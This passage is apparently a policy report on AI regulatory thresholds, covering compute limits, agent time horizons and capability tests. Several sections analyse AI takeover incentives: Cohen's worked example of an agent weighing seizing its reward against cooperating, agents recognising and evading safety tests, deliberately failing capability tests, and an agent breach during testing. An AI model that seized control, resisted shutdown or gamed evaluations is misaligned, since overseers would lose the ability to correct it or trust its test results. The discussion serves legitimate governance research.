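C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses on each token, and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Some models use only part of their parameters on any one token, and for these N is the active part.

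Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or FLOP. This is more than twice the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and about a quarter of the usual American one of 10²⁶. Reaching 10²⁶ with the same model would take about 83 trillion tokens.

Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives another estimate of training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. If the chips average 40% of full speed, a developer with 20,000 of them would need about 16 weeks to train the example model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Commission's research service also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, suggest comparing the two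 estimates to check what a developer has declared.

It is less clear which operations to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because later training usually added about 1% to the compute and developers repeat it many times for one model. The EU AI Act's recitals also include later training and the generation of synthetic data. The July FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives includes pretraining, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and reinforcement learning. In 2024, this choice barely changed the total for most models.

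### What each threshold triggers

LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as the first working example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but several legislatures have kept its compute figure. These were the main thresholds in early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
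|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ operations | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the government on training plans, security and test results |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ operations, with a higher tier above $500 million in yearly revenue | Transparency and incident reports; in the higher tier, a published safety framework |
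| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | 10²⁶ operations, set by decree | Duties to assess and reduce risks |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Bill | 10²⁶ operations, with two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending | Transparency and incident reports; then a safety framework and yearly audits; then continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | More than $100 million of computing and at least $500 million of revenue | A duty to keep the ability to shut the system down, and to report incidents |

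All six are scope thresholds. The two bills would also create emergency powers, but an order under either bill would require an official finding about a risk or an incident. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports this arrangement, arguing that compute is too imperfect a proxy to determine when a risky activity may go ahead.

The EU also uses a lower figure, 10²³ operations, as an indication that a model is general-purpose, but its guidelines consider what the model can do as well. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's example of a model that passes this figure but does not count as general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech.

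American legislators have mostly copied the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations from one another, so its repetition is not evidence that danger begins there. A Utah bill combined it with a threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue. The bill failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

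### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute indicates a model's risk better than any other measure available before the model exists. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can pose more risk. A developer that uses less compute to stay under a threshold, with the same training method, gets a weaker model. It could lower the model's score on a particular test while giving up much less capability.

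Compute is also hard to hide, because a frontier training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. A cloud company can check roughly how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code. A compute threshold also spares smaller developers, because reaching it is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, at 2024 prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

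Heim and Koessler's argument depends on a chain from compute to loss, from loss to capability and from capability to risk, and they acknowledge that every link is imperfect. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, compute and risk would have a correlation of about 0.5 (0.8³). This may be enough for deciding which models to examine, but it is a poor basis for halting one. They therefore recommend using compute as an initial filter, then testing the model itself. They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, as long as the regulator can lift any that prove unnecessary.

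### The case against compute

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute thresholds are shortsighted even as a filter. She writes that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number, and that some known harms, such as leaking private training data, grow with scale well below both figures. Better data and training methods were also letting small models overtake large ones. For example, Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters to Llama's 8 billion.

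Hooker's example is weaker than it looks because it compares parameters instead of compute. Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion training tokens, and Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama, the smaller model. By the 6ND formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations and Llama about 7.2 × 10²³. Falcon therefore has more than twenty times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. Hooker is still right that Llama did better with much less compute, but Meta had the benefit of later methods. The comparison mainly shows that a fixed threshold goes out of date, and it is not strong evidence against using compute to compare models from the same year.

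Hooker proposes an index that combines several measures of risk, and a threshold that moves automatically because it is set at a percentile of the models released each year. The percentile would keep the number of covered models manageable, but a developer could not know before training whether its model would be covered, since that would depend on what its competitors released. A percentile also has no connection to any particular danger. A threshold at the 95th percentile would cover the top 5% of a year's models whether all of that year's models were harmless or all were dangerous.

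Heim and Koessler disagree with Hooker less about using compute thresholds to stop models than about using them as filters. They think Hooker overlooks the limited role of compute thresholds in existing law, but neither paper supports halting a model permanently because of its compute.

### How efficiency wears a threshold away

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If it improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ / gᵗ after t years. The compute required falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln g years, which is about 2.1 years if we assume efficiency triples annually and 1.3 years if we assume it improves sixfold.

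| Time from now | Compute needed if efficiency improves 3× a year | Compute needed if it improves 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At the slower rate, a capability that today requires just enough training compute to cross the American threshold would require less than the EU threshold in a little over two years.

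Developers also keep building larger models, so a fixed threshold covers more of them over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues think that compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A fixed threshold can therefore come to cover too many models for its regulator, even as models below it gain the capability that worried the legislature.

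Whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. A legislature worried about unknown dangers at the frontier should raise it as the frontier moves, but one worried about a known danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, should lower it unless defences have improved. Stop rules usually concern known dangers. The July FRONTIER Act nevertheless lets the regulator raise its thresholds but not lower them, even though the regulator must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, among other factors. The European Commission can revise the EU's figure without new legislation. Biometric Update reports that under the federal bill for a testing programme at the Department of Energy, a new definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

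Thresholds in dollars also become outdated. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. They cite a doubling in operations per dollar every 2.1 years for machine learning chips. If cloud prices follow this trend and efficiency also triples each year, a capability that costs $100 million today will cost $10 million in about 1.6 years. A dollar threshold exempts smaller companies for longer than a threshold in operations does, but any given capability falls below it sooner.

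The wording of a cost threshold also affects which computing costs count. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies its $100 million test to the computing used to "develop" a system, which could include failed runs and experiments as well as the final training run.

### Why agents strain the proxy

Compared with a chatbot, an agent gets more of its ability from sources other than pretraining, such as inference compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU threshold, the revoked US order and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice, and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. Yet if an agent succeeds in 5% of independent attempts at a break-in, someone who runs it 50 times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, with no increase in training compute.

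Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10²⁴ in a system that reasons at length or samples many answers. These figures are illustrative. The developer pays for training once, but whoever runs the agent pays for the extra inference on every task. A group with little computing power might therefore obtain such an agent but be unable to run many copies.

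Reinforcement learning also makes the definition of training compute matter again. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has become more important relative to pretraining. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and the same amount on teaching the model to carry out long tasks. The model is under 10²⁶ if only pretraining counts, but at 1.2 × 10²⁶ under the FRONTIER Act's definition. The advice to leave out later training made sense when that training was 1% of the total, but it would now exclude much of what turns a model into a capable agent.

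The wider count still needs careful drafting. During reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, and the developer may discard some before adjusting the weights. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that contributes directly to changes in the released model's weights. It is unclear whether this rule covers discarded attempts, which the developer may have needed in order to find the useful ones.

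A developer can also use distillation, in which a large "teacher" model produces examples for training a smaller "student". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the student may be nearly as capable while staying below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. For example, training a student with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Generating all those tokens with the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would add about 4 × 10²⁴, at two operations per parameter per token. The total, 5.2 × 10²⁴, is below the threshold unless the regulator also counts the 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the teacher.

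The EU partly addresses the limits of compute thresholds, since the Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk based on benchmarks and other indicators. The July FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model by compute alone, so a distilled agent could fall outside it unless the total included the compute used to train the teacher model.

Regulators could measure inference as well as training. Ansari assesses 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, but rates none as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Inference also consists of huge numbers of small requests, whereas training happens in a few very large runs, and inspecting those requests could expose what users are doing. A cloud company could report a customer whose agents used an unusual amount of computing in a week, but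 it would probably have to look more closely to tell a hacking campaign from drug research. This kind of check would not cover models that people run on their own computers.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

A law that covers a company because of its size avoids some of these disputes. If a developer is in scope because it spends billions of dollars on AI, it stays in scope whether the money goes to pretraining, reinforcement learning or distillation, and nobody has to decide whether an update is a new model. The July FRONTIER Act partly takes this approach. A developer must first have trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations. The large tier then requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. The very large tier raises these thresholds to more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion, respectively. The bill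 combines affiliated companies' figures, which makes it harder to escape a tier by splitting the business.

Spending is a better test than revenue for this purpose, because a company can build a dangerous agent before it sells anything. A company that had spent $4 billion of its investors' money, trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earned $20 million would not be a frontier developer under the June discussion draft (the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*), which required more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year. Under the July text, it would be a frontier developer and subject to the emergency power. But it would still not have to publish a safety framework or commission yearly audits, because those duties apply only to the large tier, which requires both high spending and high revenue. Making either one sufficient would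 close this gap, but would also cover some companies with large revenues and modest AI projects.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a wider gap because it covers only companies that offer their systems to others and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test with a model OpenAI had not released. The revenue test could also delay coverage. If it applies to each system separately, a new company that releases its first model in March 2027 cannot be covered before January 2028, however quickly the model sells. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could perhaps correct this.

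A threshold based on company size can't replace a threshold for halting a model, because a regulator can't use size to decide which of a company's models to halt. A small company that modifies a freely available model may also create a more dangerous agent than a large company would. The case for regulating companies is strongest for duties that apply to the whole organisation, such as protecting model weights and reporting how staff use agents internally.

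### Hard caps on compute

Compute thresholds usually determine which models a rule covers, but a compute cap would forbid anyone to train a model using more than a stated number of operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes such caps, called "pause thresholds", which an expert panel would revise regularly. It argues that tests should not be the main threshold because they cannot cover every risk an advanced system might pose. A cap would also take effect before a dangerous model existed.

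A government that believes nobody can yet tell a safe frontier model from a dangerous one has reason to take this argument seriously. But a cap halts every model above it, including harmless ones, and efficiency gains make it less effective over time, as with any other compute threshold. If efficiency triples each year, the panel would have to cut the cap to a third each year to hold capability steady. A cap of 10²⁶ operations in 2027 would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ by 2031, an amount of computing that cost less than $1 million at 2024 prices. Progress might be slower under a cap, since research on better methods also needs large experiments, but it would probably not stop.

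Enforcement would become more intrusive as the cap fell. Inspectors would have to watch a few companies and data centres if the cap were 10²⁶ operations, and universities and ordinary businesses as well if it were 10²⁴. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports some governance through compute but warns that extreme versions threaten privacy and concentrate power. A government could limit the intrusion by leaving the cap at 10²⁶, but the cap would then slow the largest projects without preventing developers from reaching any particular capability.

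A cap on new training would also leave existing models unrestricted. Developers could still make agents built on these models more capable by giving them better tools and more inference compute.

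## Thresholds on how far ahead a system can plan

A compute cap applies equally to a model that forecasts the weather and to an agent that pursues a goal for months. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, proposed a narrower ban on long-term planning agents, which are systems designed to prefer one plan to another when they expect it to serve a goal better over a long period. Its five authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and Gillian Hadfield.

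"Regulating advanced artificial agents", a 2024 paper in Science, argues that a long-term planning agent has a strong incentive to take control away from people, that a sufficiently capable one might succeed, and that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in advance. It therefore proposes banning developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them.

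### The incentive to remove human control

Cohen summarised the argument in a 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy Podcast. A very advanced reinforcement learning agent is likely to be very good at maximising its reward, and maximising expected reward requires removing threats to that reward, including people who can withhold it or switch the agent off.

A system's planning horizon is how far ahead it considers the consequences of its actions. An example with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 unit of reward a day, and earns 0.8 while people supervise it. It could instead spend three days trying to seize the computer that records its reward, earning nothing during that time. The attempt has a 90% chance of success, after which the agent earns 1 unit a day. If it fails, people shut the agent down and it earns nothing more. Over a horizon of H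 days, cooperating yields 0.8H units and the attempt yields an expected 0.9 × (H − 3).

Over 10 days, cooperating is better for the agent than attempting to rebel (8 units against 6.3). The two are equal at 27 days, and over a year the attempt is better (about 326 units against 292). But if the attempt had only a 50% chance of success, cooperating would be better over any period. The proposed ban therefore covers only agents with both a long horizon and sufficient capability, since an agent with just one of these would have little reason to rebel.

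Cohen's fuller argument, from an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gathers information when the benefits outweigh the downsides. It also assumes that the agent does not rule out in advance that interfering with its reward signal would bring high reward, that experimenting with that signal has no extreme downsides, and that a successful takeover is possible.

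The assumption about interfering with the reward signal is the easiest to dispute. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but that doesn't mean the trained model wants reward. A model rewarded for repairing programs might come to aim at working programs, and faking the reward would not serve that aim. Cohen accepts that many people would refuse a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, and says nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why, so it is hard to be sure that a trained network would not turn out the same way. He replies that an agent with an open mind about where reward comes from will probably do better in a complicated world, so the most capable agents are likely to be of this kind. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about future systems.

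The objection also answers only part of the argument. An agent that really wants working programs for years to come still has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Cohen and colleagues' claim covers long-term planning agents in general, with reinforcement learning agents as their main example.

### Models that began as imitators

Pretraining teaches a language model to imitate human text, which Cohen thinks is much safer than reinforcement learning. A very good imitator may need to be smarter than a human to predict what a person will write next, but its text will advance a goal about as well as that person could. He would exempt pure imitators from the ban, however capable they became.

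In the 2024 interview, Cohen called the chatbots of the time a "kind of unholy hybrid". Developers had trained them on human ratings, which technically made them reinforcement learners, but they were weak ones whose abilities came from imitation. A critic could fairly have said then that the article described systems nobody was building.

That reply has become weaker as developers have put more effort into reinforcement learning on long tasks. According to Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell now traces the field's development to reasoning models driven by "verified rewards", scores that a program can check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. In Noema's account, these models pursue an objective relentlessly. Cohen had also warned that further training might redirect an imitator's hidden abilities towards a new objective, though he was unsure how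 easy this would be.

The exemption is hard to apply because developers combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Practically every leading model has had some reinforcement learning, so an exemption for pure imitators would cover almost none of them. An exemption for models that are mostly imitators would need a numerical limit on reinforcement learning, and neither the article's abstract nor Cohen's interview gives one.

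### Whether tests would reveal the danger

CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) describes a dilemma in testing whether an agent would seize control. The tester has to give the agent an opportunity, but if the opportunity is real, the agent may take it and succeed. A fake opportunity works only if the agent believes it is real. An agent that recognises the test can work out that it will be released only if it behaves well. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI saw more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor.

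Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a new agent would seize control if it could. If a test catches 90% of such agents and never fails a safe one, a pass lowers the chance to about 4%. If it catches only 10%, because most of them recognise the test, a pass lowers the chance only to about 28%.

One objection is that weaker agents will misbehave in tests first, giving people time to respond. Current agents already do, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Cohen answers that the tests' success could mislead everyone. Researchers might publish hundreds of papers showing that a test works on the best agents of the day, and none would apply to the first agent that saw through it. He is right that a pass would then lose its value, but a government could still halt an agent for failing, because a failure would remain strong evidence.

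The claim also applies only to tests of behaviour. Researchers who could read an agent's intentions from its internal workings would not have to trick it. Nobody can yet do this reliably enough to base a licence on it, but such readings are one kind of evidence that could justify relaxing the ban.

### Who decides what is sufficiently capable

Whether the ban halts anything depends on how "sufficiently capable" is defined. Cohen would write the definition of a long-term planning agent into law and add proxies for capability. He suggested that regulators list the capabilities that would let an agent escape human control, then estimate the computing power and type of training needed to produce them. When asked for a number of operations, he offered 10 to "the 20 something" or perhaps "the 30 something", which could differ by a factor of ten billion.

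A three-page article can reasonably leave the threshold's value to regulators, but they would struggle to determine it. An agent that could hide its intentions from a tester could also fail a capability test on purpose. Regulators would then have to rely mainly on resources, and the ban would become a compute threshold with an added condition about what the developer designed the system to do. That condition would exempt a huge model that only forecasts the weather, but it would do little to separate one frontier language model from another.

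Cohen accepts that the ban would cover some harmless agents. He doubts that anyone can draw a very tight boundary around the dangerous ones, and thinks it is too risky for governments to wait until someone does. He believes that missing a dangerous agent could lead to human extinction, so someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely could accept his reasoning about incentives and still reject the ban.

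Cohen would relax the rules once researchers could show that a capable long-term planner would decline an opportunity to take control. He said in 2024 that the field did not even have a roadmap for showing this, so developers could not know how long the halt would last.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A threshold on planning would be easier to defend if regulators could measure planning directly. The best-known candidate measure is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and a statistical review by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the five steps METR uses to obtain it.

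1. METR assembles tasks, 228 of them in the version it introduced in January 2026. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the result.
2. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in 2 hours and 8 hours give a human time of 4 hours.
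3. An agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring program and rescore them where necessary.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
5. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic regression:

log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

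Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, α reflects how capable the agent is, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β). For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.6 (an illustrative value), the 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours. On the same curve, the agent has about a 12% chance of completing a task that takes a person a working month.

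At that 12% success rate, five independent attempts would include at least one success about 46% of the time. Retrying helps less than that figure suggests because agents tend to succeed at a given task every time or never. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all sets of repeated runs in METR's data had the same result every time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A regulator would therefore learn more from knowing which long tasks an agent can do than from its average success rate.

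### The latest values and what they leave out

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes. By May 2026, METR's tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the most capable models. On the day METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and the full title of METR's update adds that the capabilities "are getting harder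 to measure".

Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for the proposed ban because long-term planning depends heavily on judgement about goals that no program can check along the way. A hacking campaign is closer to METR's checkable tasks, since the agent can usually tell whether it has got into a network. The headline time horizon may therefore be a better guide to hacking ability than to long-term planning.

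Results from real work are lower still. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours. The 50% horizon on those tasks is at most a few hours, perhaps a tenth of the working week reported for METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from figures like these that METR's chart badly misleads people about both how much agents can do and how fast that is growing.

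He has a stronger case about how long the horizon is than about how fast it is growing. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the 2-to-4-hour tasks. They now complete a larger share of tasks twice as long, which suggests that the horizon on this work more than doubled in well under a year. OpenAI cautions that employees may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the comparison could overstate or understate the growth. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that its human completion times are for someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, who needs longer than an experienced employee.

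Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. They also found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems. A model's horizon can therefore jump from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement, while the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a great deal. The longest tasks they studied took 30 hours, and nobody knows whether there is another range above that where longer tasks are barely harder. If there is, an agent's horizon could increase from a week to a month almost at once.

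*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a set of mathematical problems and cautions that the resulting time horizons summarize performance on one benchmark. They depend on the human baseline and the type of task, and do not measure any mechanism inside the model. A statute that used a model's time horizon as a threshold would have to specify the tasks, the scaffold, the success rate and how to treat runs in which the agent cheated. METR's *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) asks the US government to lead work on formal standards for measuring long-horizon autonomy, among other capabilities.

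### A stop at one working month

Suppose a legislature had passed a law in May 2026 that halts the release of any agent with a 50% time horizon of at least one working month, or about 167 hours (a 2,000-hour year divided by twelve). Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would have to double log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 times to reach that threshold, and how soon it did so would depend on the doubling time.

METR's January 2026 data showed the length of tasks AI models can complete doubling every 89 days for models released since 2024, and about every 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are often near four months. Poleg, using METR's results file, estimates about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. The choice of starting year therefore changes the estimate more than any recent model does.

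| Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours from 16 hours | Time to reach 167 hours from 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 196 days | 22 months | 13 months |

The legislature would have expected the first halt between March 2027 and March 2028. The last column shows the remaining wait from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, if the reported working week (40 hours) is accurate. None of these dates deserves much confidence as a forecast. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the exponential trend as a measured pattern and warns against presenting it as a law.

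The success rate in the rule also matters. METR's 80% horizons are a sixth to a quarter of its 50% horizons, so a rule that required 80% success on month-long tasks would take effect two or more doublings later than one that required 50%, or 8 to 10 months later if horizons double every four months. The higher rate would make sense if the law were meant to cover agents that can replace employees. If it were meant to cover agents useful to an attacker who can tolerate failures, even 50% would probably be too high.

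A government would also need month-long tasks to test against. At an assumed $100 an hour, four human attempts at one such task would cost about $67,000, and 50 tasks would cost about $3.3 million, which is small compared with the cost of halting a frontier model. It would be harder to find month-long tasks that a program can score fairly, and enough people who can finish them. METR says its current evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, and longer tasks would make them take longer.

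### Why a long task need not require a long plan

*Agent Design Space*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, illustrates different planning horizons by comparing a dog that comes when called, for a reward a few seconds away, with a person who works hard now for a holiday next year. METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how far ahead an agent plans. It doesn't measure how long the agent works either, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

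An agent that plans only a short way ahead can still finish a long task. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that acts forever but plans only N steps ahead at any moment. Such an agent never works to gain a new capability whose benefits would come only after more than N steps. Similarly, a coding agent might complete a month of human work by repairing 3,000 small faults one after another, without ever planning beyond the next fault. Conversely, a program that takes a second to choose investments for a pension due in 30 years has a very long planning horizon but may fail at almost every task in METR's suite.

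*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that, in practice, a system that gets around many unexpected obstacles over a long project without wandering off must contain something that steers towards the result. This is persuasive for projects where early choices limit later ones, such as designing a new chip, but less so when a person or a scaffold has already divided the work into short pieces. METR tries to exclude tasks that split easily, and does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, so its measure of time horizons probably has some connection with planning. But a threshold on time horizons would still halt systems that finish long tasks by patiently fixing problems as they arise, as well as systems that plan far ahead.

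Officials could try to measure the planning horizon more directly by having an agent run a simulated shop and offering it a machine that costs $100 and earns $10 a day. An agent that buys the machine when 12 days remain, but not when 8 remain, is looking at least 10 days ahead. Existing tests do not measure planning horizons this directly. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) notes that most realistic benchmarks measure completion rates, and that agents could not behave consistently over extended periods in tests of long-term coherence.

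A user could tell the agent in a test like the shop to maximise profit by Friday or over ten years, and its choices would change with the instruction. The user therefore partly sets the agent's planning horizon, so there may be no single value for a regulator to measure in the model. At most, a test could establish how far ahead the model can plan when asked.

Training records would give a regulator a firmer basis for a threshold. A developer knows how much time can pass in training between an action and the last reward that depends on it, and a law could limit that interval. Cohen has proposed an agent along these lines, called Boxed Myopic AI. A person talks with the agent in a sealed room and must press a button to leave. The button ends the episode before the door opens, so nothing that happens outside can affect the reward the agent is maximising. The agent might understand how its advice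 would change the world and still have no incentive to influence those changes.

The sealed room makes the agent slow to use, which Cohen acknowledges would be inconvenient for some purposes. A company that wants an agent to answer customers all day would not accept it. Limiting the training interval without requiring a sealed room would burden developers less, but it would provide weaker protection, because an agent trained on one-day tasks could still have learned general planning methods that work over a year.

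### A predictor instead of an agent

Bengio has since proposed a different way to set the limit. His "Scientist AI" would be a predictor with no goals of its own. One part would generate possible explanations of its data, each with a probability, and another would answer questions by weighing those explanations. Whereas an ordinary language model learns what people are likely to write, Scientist AI would learn how likely a statement is to be true. It would treat the sentence "this drug is safe" only as evidence that somebody wrote it.

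If this distinction worked, a legislature could restrict only systems that choose actions to reach a goal, and leave predictors alone however capable they became. It would not need to decide how many hours or days of planning are too many. The distinction is attractive because it depends on a system's purpose rather than on a measured quantity that rises every few months.

The difficulty is that a good predictor provides most of what a planner needs. Suppose a short program uses the predictor to generate a thousand possible plans and estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, then carries out the plan with the highest probability. It then gives the predictor the results and repeats the process. The predictor is unchanged and still has no goal of its own, but the predictor and the program together prefer one plan to another because it serves a goal better. If the goal is far enough in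 the future, the combination meets Cohen's definition of a long-term planning agent.

The distinction between kinds of system therefore holds only when the predictor is used without the loop. The distinction could still be useful inside a company that guards the predictor's weights and controls which programs can query it. The company would have a powerful research tool whose own training gave it no reason to resist being switched off, whereas an agent trained on long-term rewards might have such a reason whatever software surrounded it. Publishing the weights would remove this advantage, because anyone could then write the loop.

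Training could also blur the line between predicting events and influencing them. If a developer rewarded a predictor for forecasts that came true after people had read them, the predictor could earn more reward by making self-fulfilling forecasts. A warning that a bank will fail, for example, can start a run that makes it fail. The developer would have to train the predictor without rewarding it for such effects, and an inspector would have to check that the developer had done so.

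Bengio also suggests using Scientist AI as a guard for agents that other people build. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and software would block the action if the probability exceeded a set limit. This limit is difficult to set for long tasks, because an agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, has about a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. The guard would have to judge the whole sequence as well as each action, which means predicting the outcome of the agent's plan.

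## Thresholds on dangerous capabilities

A government that cannot measure how far ahead an agent plans can still test what the agent is able to do. A threshold on dangerous capabilities applies directly to an ability people fear, such as breaking into hospital networks, rather than to a quantity that tends to accompany it. This makes it the most natural candidate for a stop threshold, and several developers already use such thresholds in their own policies. Testing for these capabilities is difficult because nobody can stage the real event.

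### From a feared harm to a verdict

Testers have to work backwards from the harm. Suppose officials fear that an agent could black out a city. An attacker would have to get into the electricity company's office network, cross to the computers that control the grid, and switch off enough equipment to cause a blackout. If most human attackers fail at the second step, the testers build a replica of the two networks and see whether the agent can get from one to the other. They might decide in advance that the agent has the capability if it succeeds in at least 5 of 20 runs.

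The result can overstate or understate the danger. The replica may have no staff watching for intruders, so an agent that succeeds there might fail against a real company. If the testers gave the agent a poor scaffold, someone with better tools could succeed where they failed. The step that defeats most people may also be easy for an agent, which can try thousands of approaches without getting tired.

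Concluding from a score of 5 in 20 runs that a model could black out a city requires a judgement about how closely the replica resembles the real system. Two officials who agree on the score could still disagree about whether the model is that dangerous. If a statute sets the threshold score in advance, officials don't have to settle this question because the drafters have already made the judgement.

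### Four capabilities that could trigger a halt

Cyberattack is the easiest of the main candidate capabilities to test. A program can check whether an agent has broken into a computer, and testers can repeat the attempt hundreds of times on an isolated network. But the network has to stay isolated, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

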